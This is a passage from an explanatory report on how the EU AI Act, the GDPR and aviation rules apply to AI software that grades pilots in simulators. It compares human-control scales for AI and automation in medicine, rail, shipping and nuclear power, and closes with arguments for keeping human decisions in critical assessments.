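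The Act does not define a vocational training institution, but a school that a regulator has approved to train pilots fits the ordinary meaning of the term. The Dutch trial at EPST, which scores candidates before training begins, is close to the Commission's main example for 3(a), a system that evaluates applications to determine eligibility. The recruitment examples in the European Commission's *Employment* include software that measures pilot candidates' eyesight and reaction speed and decides whether they qualify for long-haul or short-haul flying. The Commission counts it as high-risk.

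It is less clear whether entry 3(b) covers grading during a course. Its wording covers formative assessment, since it includes learning outcomes used to steer learning, but the Commission's examples are narrower. A learning assistant that reports on pupils is high-risk because the teacher also uses its reports for final grades. The entry does not cover a pronunciation coach whose feedback only the learner uses. SimInstructorAI also falls outside the entry, since hobbyists use it at home and it leads to no certificate. A flight school's product that scores every exercise and reports to the instructor probably falls within it if the reports help to decide when a trainee is ready for the skill test.

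Recurrent checks fit the employment heading better, because the people in the simulator are workers, not students. The Commission excludes software that gives employees feedback on voluntary training modules and has no influence on managers' decisions. A recurrent check, by contrast, is compulsory, and a pilot who fails it can't fly until the airline retrains and rechecks them. In another example, a tutoring platform that automatically suspends tutors with low scores, the Commission reads "termination" to cover any decision that deprives workers of continued engagement. That could include a pilot whom the software grounds. The guidelines also extend to freelancers and the self-employed, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, so contract pilots have the same protection.

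There may be a gap between the two headings. A pilot without an employer can pay an independent examiner for a proficiency check, and is then neither a school's student nor the examiner's worker. On a strict reading, a tool built only for such checks would match no entry, although the pilot could lose the right to work because of its output. The gap matters less in practice because a vendor would also want to sell to schools and airlines, and selling to them makes the product high-risk.

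### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as averaging a trainee's marks.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed report.
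- It detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, and doesn't replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing the documents in an applicant's file.

Data Protection Report notes that the Commission wants all four read narrowly. The provider must also document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

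A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for any of the exceptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their performance at work. Software that judges a named pilot's flying from their flight data fits this definition very well, so most grading tools don't qualify for the exceptions, however minor their role. The Commission doesn't apply the definition as broadly as it could, since it exempts a calculator that averages named students' grades.

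A tool such as Navi AI, which summarises a training flight, may not qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks because it also selects the key moments. Under the draft guidelines, the exception does not cover functions that structure or feed outputs with a material influence on an individual case. Such influence would matter more in a check than in a debrief.

The exception for detecting deviations is the most useful to training departments, because it could cover software that checks whether instructors grade alike. In the Commission's example, a tool learns how instructors usually grade and flags a sudden change, such as low grades for work that earned high ones before. A person then investigates and decides whether to adjust anything. A tool that displayed "you usually give this a four" before the instructor had entered a grade would not qualify for the exception, because it would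 influence an unfinished assessment.

Tracking named instructors can also make a system high-risk. Data Protection Report describes a similar example from the guidelines, in which software evaluates a recruiter's deviations from earlier patterns in light of the recruiter's personal characteristics. This is profiling in the Commission's view, so the software is high-risk. The Commission does exempt a hiring audit that uses anonymised data. A safer approach for an airline would be to look for drift across its instructors as a group, without names. If a manager uses the output to help decide whose instructor role to renew, the system is evaluating workers, and 4(b) applies to the instructors themselves.

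### Why an instructor's authority doesn't change the class

EASA's levels depend on how much authority the end user keeps, but that authority has no effect on classification under the AI Act. The European Commission reasons in its draft that human involvement can't alter a system's purpose. It treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, and warns providers that they can't escape that status "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

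Four of the five versions of the simulator software in the previous section grade the pilot. They range from 1B to 3A on EASA's scale, but all four are high-risk under Annex III because they evaluate a pilot. The annotated replay may fall outside both schemes if it only compares the heading with a tolerance that an engineer wrote by hand, since the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer its outputs.

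Classifying by purpose is practical because the vendor must settle the class before selling the product, when nobody knows how hurried the instructors will be. It also prevents vendors from avoiding a stricter class by adding a "confirm" button, which almost any product can have. One of the Commission's employment examples is a ride-hailing platform where human oversight of drivers' pay is nominal and appeals rarely change anything. Vendors also cannot avoid a stricter class by dividing a product into harmless modules, because the Commission assesses connected components as a whole.

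The drawback of classifying by purpose is that careful design does not lower a system's risk class. Software that hides its proposed grade until the instructor has entered one is classified the same way as software that enters the grade itself. The Commission does let the order of work matter in one case. It exempts a tool that a human proctor uses to confirm or deny an existing suspicion of cheating, because the tool improves a completed human activity. By analogy, software that only checks an instructor's finished grade might also be exempt, though the profiling rule could well prevent this.

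### Which law governs a grading tool in a simulator

Aviation has its own safety law, and the AI Act partly defers to it. Section B of Annex I covers sectors such as aviation, rail and marine equipment. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to a system that is high-risk under Article 6(1) because of a Section B product. The main requirements apply later, through the sector's own rules. For aviation, Article 108 obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules.

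As worded, this carve-out does not cover the grading tool, because it applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), and the tool is high-risk under Annex III. The aviation entry in Section B does not cover training simulators either, since it is limited to the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and their equipment. For rail, Section B lists the directive on the technical compatibility of the rail system, but Annex I does not list the separate directive on train drivers' licences. On this reading, the AI Act applies in full to software that grades pilots or train drivers, in addition to aviation or rail rules.

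The opposite reading relies on how the EU has treated aviation as a whole. Aviation authorities already approve simulators, training organisations and examiners. In July 2026 the amending regulation added the duty from Article 108 to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law. One is Article 27, the basis for rules on training organisations, simulators, instructors and examiners. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls the change narrow, but it matters here because the earlier list omitted pilot training. According to the regulation's recital, the AI requirements should not interfere with aviation's existing governance. An airline could argue that the EU wants aviation rules to apply the AI requirements to simulator training, and that applying the Act directly would duplicate them.

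The weak point in that argument is that the new duty covers only AI systems that are safety components, and it isn't obvious that a grading tool is one. Its purpose is arguably to prevent accidents, by keeping unready pilots out of aircraft. But a safety component has to be part of a product or of another AI system, and under the draft guidelines, danger is judged in the context of that product. A faulty grader doesn't endanger the people in the simulator. Any harm would come later, in an aircraft, after an examiner has signed the form.

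The first reading is stronger because nothing in the Act exempts an Annex III system for being in a simulator. When a system falls under both Annex III and the product laws listed in Section A, the Act requires providers to follow the product law's assessment procedure. It has no such rule for Section B, so if a court found that a grading tool was also a safety component of an aviation product, the overlap would be unresolved. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until it does, vendors would be unwise to rely on the aviation exemption.

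### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Article 6(1) systems. The amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026 and published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and lists one finished harmonised standard, on quality management.

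The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A grading tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without being subject to the Act's high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a state flight school or a licensing authority, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives vendors an incentive to launch early, although software soon becomes dated without significant changes.

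### What the overseer must be able to do

Human control comes back in once a system is high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
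- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For the first officer's engine failure, this would mean telling the instructor how often the software samples the heading and whether it ignores wind. Showing the plot would help the instructor interpret the proposed grade, and a field for a different grade would allow an override. Automation bias is the hardest to design for, because a warning on the screen is easy to ignore. Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, so a vendor would not be in breach merely because an instructor who could overrule every proposal never did. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act in most cases requires two competent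 people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for grades.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the airline, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't define authority. If the word has EASA's meaning, an airline that lets only a manager remove a proposed fail hasn't given its instructors authority. If the airline names the manager as the overseer, it would have trouble showing that someone who didn't see the gust is competent to judge that flight. Support arguably includes time, which the instructor with one minute before the next crew lacks.

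The airline must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell workers and their representatives about the system before introducing it, and inform people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. The logs could matter most, because they can show how often instructors change a proposed grade.

### What a trainee can demand

A pilot who fails an assessment can ask for an explanation under Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Losing permission to fly should easily count as a significant effect. Article 86 gives a right only to an explanation, so a pilot who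 wants a different result must still appeal under aviation rules.

The EU did not postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the high-risk classification, and those rules don't apply until December 2027. A pilot who failed today would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

GDPR Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis for an employer, since a pilot can hardly refuse. When a decision is justified by a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

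The word "solely" seems to exempt nearly every airline, because someone always signs the form, but the Court of Justice made that defence much weaker in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, gave a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

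The grading software resembles SCHUFA's credit scoring in one respect. If instructors accept its proposed fails almost automatically, a pilot can argue that the software made the decision and the signature was a formality. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while a vendor often processes data on the airline's behalf. An instructor has also watched the pilot fly, whereas a loan officer may know little beyond the file. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. An airline's logs could provide similar evidence, but if instructors agree with 98% of proposals, they may be deferring to the software, or the software may usually be right.

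In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court later ruled that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A vendor can't meet this requirement just by handing over an algorithm. For a failed engine-out exercise, a useful answer would give the tolerance, how many seconds the pilot spent outside it, and whether the software allowed for wind.

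These rights help people whom a decision harms, but they don't address passing a pilot who should have failed. The version of the software that passes pilots automatically might never produce a complaint, because pilots who pass have little reason to ask a court for an explanation. Preventing or catching wrong passes therefore depends on the Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management, and on aviation's oversight of examiners.

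### Stress, gaze and the ban on emotion recognition

One part of the Act already applies to training technology. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

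The ban is directly relevant to platforms such as Simvidence, which tracks a pilot's gaze, face and voice in the simulator. Under the Act's recitals, emotions include surprise but not physical states such as fatigue, so detecting fatigue in professional pilots isn't emotion recognition. Nor is detecting obvious expressions and movements, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. Software may therefore record that a pilot stared at one instrument for eight seconds after an alarm, but labelling the pilot "surprised" would bring it within the definition. Similarly, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, eye tracking in online exams is lawful unless the system also uses it to detect anxiety.

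Stress is harder to place because it is partly a physical state and partly an emotion. An airline might invoke the safety exception, since training can reduce the danger of a pilot freezing under stress. But nobody is at risk in a simulator, and the 2025 guidelines do not count general monitoring of stress at work as a safety reason. They do allow emotion recognition in role-play for training actors or teachers, provided the results can't affect the person's evaluation or certification. If regulators applied the same condition to pilots, a stress reading could inform a private debrief, but an airline could not use it in a proficiency check or keep it for a later promotion decision.

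Medical and safety reasons are the only exceptions to the ban, so a pilot's agreement does not lift it. A system that fits the safety exception is still high-risk under a separate entry for emotion recognition, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* notes that deployers must tell people about the system before or when they are first exposed to it.

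## Scales of human control in medicine, rail and other sectors

Medicine, railways, shipping and nuclear power also have schemes for dividing work between people and machines. Most cover machines that do the job itself, such as reading a scan or driving a train, and not machines that judge the people who do it. Their numbers look alike but are not directly comparable. The rail scale mostly describes the staff on a train, the main American medical scale describes services that doctors bill for, and a ship with a high number may have a person steering it the whole way.

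### What American doctors bill for

American doctors bill for their work with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. When a company wants a code for a service that uses AI, the panel in charge of the list needs words for what the software contributes. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* provides three categories, which the panel revised in May 2026:

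- Assistive software supplies relevant data, such as marks on a scan, but no score and no conclusion. A doctor has to interpret the result and report on it.
- Augmentative software turns its input into something different in kind, such as a risk score. Adding up or averaging measurements doesn't count, and there must be evidence that the score contributes to the patient's care.
- Autonomous software derives its own measures and interprets them without a doctor taking part at the time.

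The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor accepts or rejects. At Level II, the software gives the doctor a reasonable chance to stop it, for example through an alert, before it acts on its recommendation. At Level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

The AMA's term "autonomous" therefore covers software that can't act until a doctor agrees. EASA would probably put such software at 1B, where the person has full authority. The AMA chose the term because the software reaches its conclusion alone, whereas EASA considers what happens to the conclusion afterwards.

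The revision also changed what doctors do at Level III. The earlier wording of the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* left it to the doctor to contest the treatment. Now the doctor must also oversee the software and review its performance, typically over many interventions, to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals. This makes sense for a device like an automatic insulin pump, because nobody could approve every dose, but a doctor can look at a month of blood sugar readings.

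Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the categories, predicts in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". That is right for Level I, but at Level III the patient may be treated before the physician makes any judgment.

The categories indicate little about risk or about AI itself. The AMA deliberately leaves "AI" undefined, so a hand-written formula and a neural network can share a category. The taxonomy's main use is to give companies, doctors and insurers the same words for the same service. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the list had one AI code in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43, in fields that include heart disease, cancer and eye care.

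### What a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws a line where the AMA has a scale. Software on one side of it is a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Software on the other side is ordinary decision support, which it doesn't. Congress set the criteria in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads them. The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one from 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Decision support escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

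- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

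The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by listing the inputs, explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and reporting how well it did in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. These recommendations are more specific than the AI Act's duty to let people interpret an output, and a vendor of grading software could adopt most of them.

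The FDA doesn't accept that a professional can independently review a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because there probably isn't time. It bases this view on automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program becomes a regulated device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

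Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The law firm also notes that the agency has moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The practical effect is much the same, but the fourth criterion is a more logical place for it, since a hurried doctor lacks the chance to check the software's advice.

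The FDA's distinction between device and non-device software resembles EASA's idea that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully verifies its output. Both can lighten the requirements for software that people can check, while the AI Act's classification by purpose does not. EASA's idea depends on somebody actually checking, but the FDA's criterion depends on whether the developer intends the software to let people check its suggestions. Software therefore doesn't become a device when a doctor accepts every suggestion unread.

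### Surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for surgical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. At Level 0, the robot only reproduces the surgeon's movements, though it may scale them down. At Level 1, the robot assists, for example by holding an instrument within safe boundaries, while the surgeon stays in continuous control. At Level 2, the surgeon hands over a particular task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out under supervision.

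A Level 3 robot draws up one or more plans, and the surgeon selects or approves one. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises, and a Level 5 robot does the whole operation alone. In 2024, Lee and colleagues applied the scale to FDA-cleared robots and rated most of them Level 1.

Yang and colleagues also saw a legal problem at the top of the scale. The FDA regulates devices, but a robot that makes medical decisions is arguably practising medicine, which other bodies regulate in the United States. Unlike an autopilot, which is still aircraft equipment when given more authority, a surgical robot with enough authority starts to do work for which a person would need a licence, and nobody has settled who would examine it. The scale is a research proposal and is not binding.

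### Who is on the train

Rail has the oldest scale in wide use. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*, the International Association of Public Transport first defined grades of automation (GoA), and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted them in its standard IEC 62290-1. The current edition, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), covers metros and similar urban lines from GoA 1 to GoA 4. Writers sometimes add GoA 0 for trams driven by sight.

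| Grade | Who drives | Who handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0, on sight | A driver, who also has to avoid the train ahead | The driver |
| GoA 1, non-automated | A driver, while an automatic system guards against overspeeding and passing a stop point | The driver |
| GoA 2, semi-automated | The system, after a driver in the cab starts it | The driver, who also watches the track ahead |
| GoA 3, driverless | The system, including departure | An attendant on the train, who can take control |
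| GoA 4, unattended | The system | The system and control-room staff, with nobody on board to take over |

For GoA 0, IEB Media (2025) gives the example of a train leaving a storage lane, whose operator must make sure the switches are in the right position. For main lines, EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) uses the same grades from 1 to 4. EUG is the users' group for ERTMS, Europe's common signalling system, and its requirements for GoA 3 and 4 are still only for information.

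Rail's grades of automation (GoA) mostly describe which jobs the staff on the train still do. Driverless metros ran for decades before today's machine learning, using rules that engineers wrote in advance. A GoA 4 metro may therefore contain no AI, in which case it would have no level on EASA's scale.

A GoA 4 system also has less freedom than a reader might expect from the number. EUG specifies that automatic train operation "is not a safety critical system". It may drive the train only where a separate system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), stops it from driving too fast and keeps the train within the track that the signalling has cleared. The software that replaces the driver is therefore separate from ETCS, which prevents collisions, and engineers put most of their safety evidence into ETCS.

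A train's grade of automation can change during a journey because it depends on what both the train and the track support. EASA's AI level is fixed for each product, so an airline can find it in the product's documentation.

AI matters more once driverless trains leave closed track. A metro can keep people off the line with fences and platform doors, but a main line has level crossings, animals and trespassers, and without a driver the train needs another way to detect them. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2025), from the EU's rail research partnership Europe's Rail, sets out 21 use cases for such a train, beginning with obstacle detection, and a chain of reactions for each. It assumes trains running at grade of automation (GoA) 3 or 4, with or without a remote driver monitoring them. A fenced metro and a freight train that depends on a trained camera model would both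 be GoA 4, but the evidence needed to trust them is very different.

### What rail bodies have said about AI

Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) has drawn the clearest distinction between AI and highly automated systems. *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation* (Leach, 2026) explains that AI adapts and reasons from probabilities, so it is less predictable, and staff find it harder to form and keep an accurate picture of what it will do. *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (Leach, McCulloch and Arnes, 2026) uses this distinction to develop principles for rail, meant to help AI improve people's decisions and reduce the risk that it impairs them.

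Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), led by the Dutch track manager ProRail, includes a task analysis and a study of what passengers expect from automatic trains. A task analysis suits a scale built on staffing, because a railway that removes a driver has to find out everything the driver did, including tasks nobody wrote down.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, published its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) on 29 May 2026 after a request from ministers. The plan aims for clarity within existing law and covers safety risks, authorisation, data and possible controlled trials. Railway PRO's *The UK is laying the groundwork for AI in the rail sector* reports that ORR doesn't see its role as regulating AI as such. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised to set out the safety risks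 and its expectations by the end of September. Rail companies therefore have a regulator's timetable and some good design principles, but their scale still doesn't show how much AI is in a train.

### Ships with no one on the bridge

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sorted autonomous ships into four degrees when it began to review its rules in 2018. At degree one, seafarers are on board and some operations run automatically. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship with seafarers still on board, and at degree three they control it with no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's own operating system makes the decisions. The degrees combine where people are with who makes the decisions, so a person on shore may steer a degree three ship as closely as a captain on board would.

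In May 2026, IMO adopted a non-mandatory safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code), which took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. IMO planned to begin organising a period of practical experience with the code at its December session, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and for it to enter into force in January 2032.

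The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), treats each function separately instead of giving the whole ship one number. Its definition of a control action covers the four functions that EASA uses. For each mode of operation, the operator documents which functions are autonomous or remote, who or what performs them, who supervises, and where everyone is. The mode can change between phases of a voyage.

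Under the code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode and have the means to intervene, even from shore. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions and override it, which the code defines as taking over control. They should also have "ample time" and enough information to take charge, a requirement more explicit than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. A degree four ship with no human responsible for it would not comply with these provisions.

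IMO wants the people responsible always to be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function without risk to the outcome. It also allows one remote centre to operate several ships, which makes attention the hard part. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, for example, IMO says the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. That is a sensible safeguard, but a person with two ships in trouble at once can't give both of them ample time.

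### Reactors and the levels for AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its scale specifically for AI. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 lists five levels, which it calls notional, starting with no AI at Level 0. Level 1 AI gives insight that doesn't affect the plant's safety, security or control, such as help with scheduling. Level 2 AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out the recommendations. Level 3 AI decides and operates under human supervision, and Level 4 AI is fully autonomous and does so without supervision.

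The NRC's scale combines authority with consequences, which EASA keeps separate. In a nuclear plant, a tool that suggests something harmless and one that suggests something dangerous are at different levels, even if a person decides in both cases. EASA would put both at 1B and distinguish them by assurance level. The NRC's scale is quicker to read, but "Level 2" doesn't show whether the software has more authority than Level 1 software or just a more dangerous job.

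Unlike the rail grades, the NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation follows rules that people set beforehand, as when a reactor's protection system triggers because a reading passes its limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Reactors have long relied on automation for their most urgent safety actions, so the NRC isn't opposed to machines acting alone, but it wants to examine more closely those whose behaviour comes from training.

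None of this binds plant operators. In an October 2024 report, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. Its recent work may appear under "super intelligence", because the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with that term on its pages since a September 2026 executive order. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the two terms refer to the same technologies.

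### The scales side by side

| Scheme | What it measures | Who decides | Can a person override? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA AI levels | Authority shared between the AI and its end user | The user at Level 1; the AI, with less and less supervision, from 2A | Yes to 2B, selected decisions at 3A, no at 3B | Guidance, with some force through special conditions for aircraft |
| AMA categories | The software's output and its role in care | A doctor, except where Level II or III software acts unless stopped | Yes, but at Level III after treatment starts | Guidance for wording billing codes |
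| FDA line | The kind of data, and whether a professional can check the advice | The professional, for software outside device rules | Yes | Criteria in law; the FDA's reading of them isn't binding |
| Surgical robot levels | How much of an operation the robot plans and performs | The surgeon to Level 3, the robot above it | Yes to Level 4 | None |
| Grades of automation | Which driving and emergency tasks staff keep | The driver to GoA 1; from GoA 2 the system, within signalling limits | The driver at GoA 2, an attendant at GoA 3, the control room at GoA 4 | Voluntary standard that transport authorities decide how to apply |
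| IMO degrees and MASS Code | Where people are, and which functions are remote or autonomous | Crew, remote operators or software, by function | Yes, under the code | Code not mandatory; binding version expected in 2032 |
| NRC levels | Reliance on people, and effect on plant safety | A person to Level 2, the AI above it | Yes to Level 3 | None |

A rating of three means something different on each of these scales. A Level 3 surgical robot waits for the surgeon to approve its plan. A degree three ship may have a person steering it from shore. A GoA 3 train drives itself but carries an attendant. Level III medical software begins treatment before the doctor looks at it, and an EASA Level 3B system has no human overseer.

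### A metro and an eye test

Machines that rightly share a label can be under very different control. A GoA 4 metro runs without a driver and is commonly called autonomous. IDx-DR, a device the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease, is also autonomous in the AMA's terms. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in a year, without a specialist reading the photographs.

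When something goes wrong on a metro, the train usually stops. If a door opens or the train loses contact with the signalling, it brakes, and the control room sees that it is stationary. Stopping can leave passengers stuck in a tunnel, but it gives staff time to intervene. They only need to notice that the train has a problem, not drive better than the software.

The eye test has no equivalent of stopping. If the software misses the disease, the patient gets the same result as a healthy person and goes home. The clinic's doctor can override the result by referring the patient to a specialist anyway. But the clinic uses the device because its staff don't usually interpret eye photographs, and the doctor has no reason to doubt a false all-clear.

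Protection therefore has to come almost entirely before and after the test. The FDA regulates the software as a device because it analyses images, whether or not a doctor reviews the result. In a trial with 900 patients, the device caught about 87% of those with the disease and missed roughly one in eight. It also rejects poor-quality photographs, and repeating the test each year gives it another chance to catch what it missed. These safeguards are reasonable for a disease that usually develops slowly. They would be unacceptable for a train, because a later check can't make up for a missed red signal.

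When assessment software wrongly fails a pilot, the pilot will complain and somebody will look at the recording, just as people notice when a train brakes for no reason. A wrong pass, like a missed diagnosis, gives nobody a reason to look again.

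## Which assessments are critical enough to need a human decision

The European heads of training asked for human authority over "critical assessments". How much they were asking for depends on what counts as critical.

An assessment is critical if its result can grant, maintain, restrict or remove permission to do safety-critical work. The yearly proficiency check is critical even for a pilot who passes easily, because a fail would have grounded them. The grade for one practice landing isn't critical if only the next lesson depends on it. A grade that affects a pilot's bonus but not their right to fly isn't critical either, although the EU AI Act may well class the software behind it as high-risk.

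The definition also covers tests that nobody wants a person to mark. A pilot who fails the written examination doesn't get the type rating, which makes even a multiple-choice paper critical, though computers have marked those for decades. So an assessment doesn't need a human decision just because it affects what someone is permitted to do. The need for one also depends on how dangerous a wrong pass would be, how much a wrong fail would harm the candidate, how easy either mistake is to undo, and how much of the standard a machine can measure.

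In its manual on language testing, ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, calls the English tests that pilots and air traffic controllers take "exceptionally high-stakes", because a poor test can leave a gap in safety or badly damage a career. A wrong pass is harder to undo than a wrong fail, because a candidate can appeal against a fail but a wrong pass usually lasts until the next test. In the EU, pilots with the minimum level of English must retake the test every four years. Pilots at the top level never have to, so one wrongly placed there can keep that rating for a whole career.

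| Assessment | A wrong pass | A wrong fail | Next test that could catch a wrong pass | What a machine can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure in a pilot's yearly check | An unready pilot flies passengers | The pilot can't fly until retrained and rechecked | Within a year | Heading and speed, but little of the pilot's judgement |
| Written paper for a type rating | A gap in the pilot's knowledge | A delay and another attempt | The skill test, usually within months | Everything, once people have set the answers |
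| Aviation English test | A misunderstanding on the radio, perhaps in an emergency | The pilot may lose international work | Four years at the minimum level, never at the top | Speech, but less of how a pilot clears up confusion |
| Car driving test on a closed track | A dangerous new driver | A short wait | Often none | Nearly everything on the track, which has no traffic |

### Why a person should decide

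The argument for requiring a human decision has four premises: sensors can't measure some kinds of competence, a person must be accountable for the result, candidates deserve a hearing, and machines fail in unfamiliar ways.

A simulator doesn't record everything an examiner judges. During the engine failure, it records the heading but not whether the first officer noticed that the captain had misheard a call. People also agree least about this part of the job. When 85 instructors graded one event, their scores ranged from two to five, presumably because they disagreed about things the simulator doesn't record. Leaving pilots' judgement out of the grade would make results more consistent, but pilots could then pass without demonstrating it.

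Better sensors also change what can be measured. An inspector sitting beside a learner driver can't easily watch the driver's eyes. *ALT* (Nambi, Mehta et al., 2019) describes a smartphone system that tracks them throughout the test and probably detects mirror checks more reliably than the inspector does.

The second premise, about accountability, implies that some person or body must answer for every result, but not that a person must do the grading. An examiner signs the report and can lose the right to examine over it, and nobody can discipline software in that way. But a transport office can answer for the results of its test track, just as an examination board answers for a paper that a computer marked.

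Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that authorities must treat people fairly before taking something from them. This right does not necessarily require a human grader, because a hearing can come after a machine has decided. In an ordinary Indian driving test, as Microsoft describes it, the evaluator's result is final even if the candidate disagrees, whereas an automated test can at least leave a video as evidence for an appeal. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) adds that contesting a decision means examining one already made, so developers need to make each step traceable. Reviewing the video counts as a hearing only if an official can then change the result. A human examiner can ask the pilot at the debrief why they did what they did, which comes earlier than a hearing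 and is often more useful.

Machines can also go wrong in ways that no examiner would. Nambi and colleagues found that methods which tracked only the driver's head tended to fail in real driving, because people often check their surroundings with a quick glance. Such a system could fail a careful driver who moved only their eyes, and pass one who turned their head without looking. Human mistakes are more familiar but not rare. Examiners get tired, favour people they know and sometimes take bribes. Engineers who find a software fault can correct it for everybody, but until then it affects every candidate, whereas a bad examiner affects only their own.

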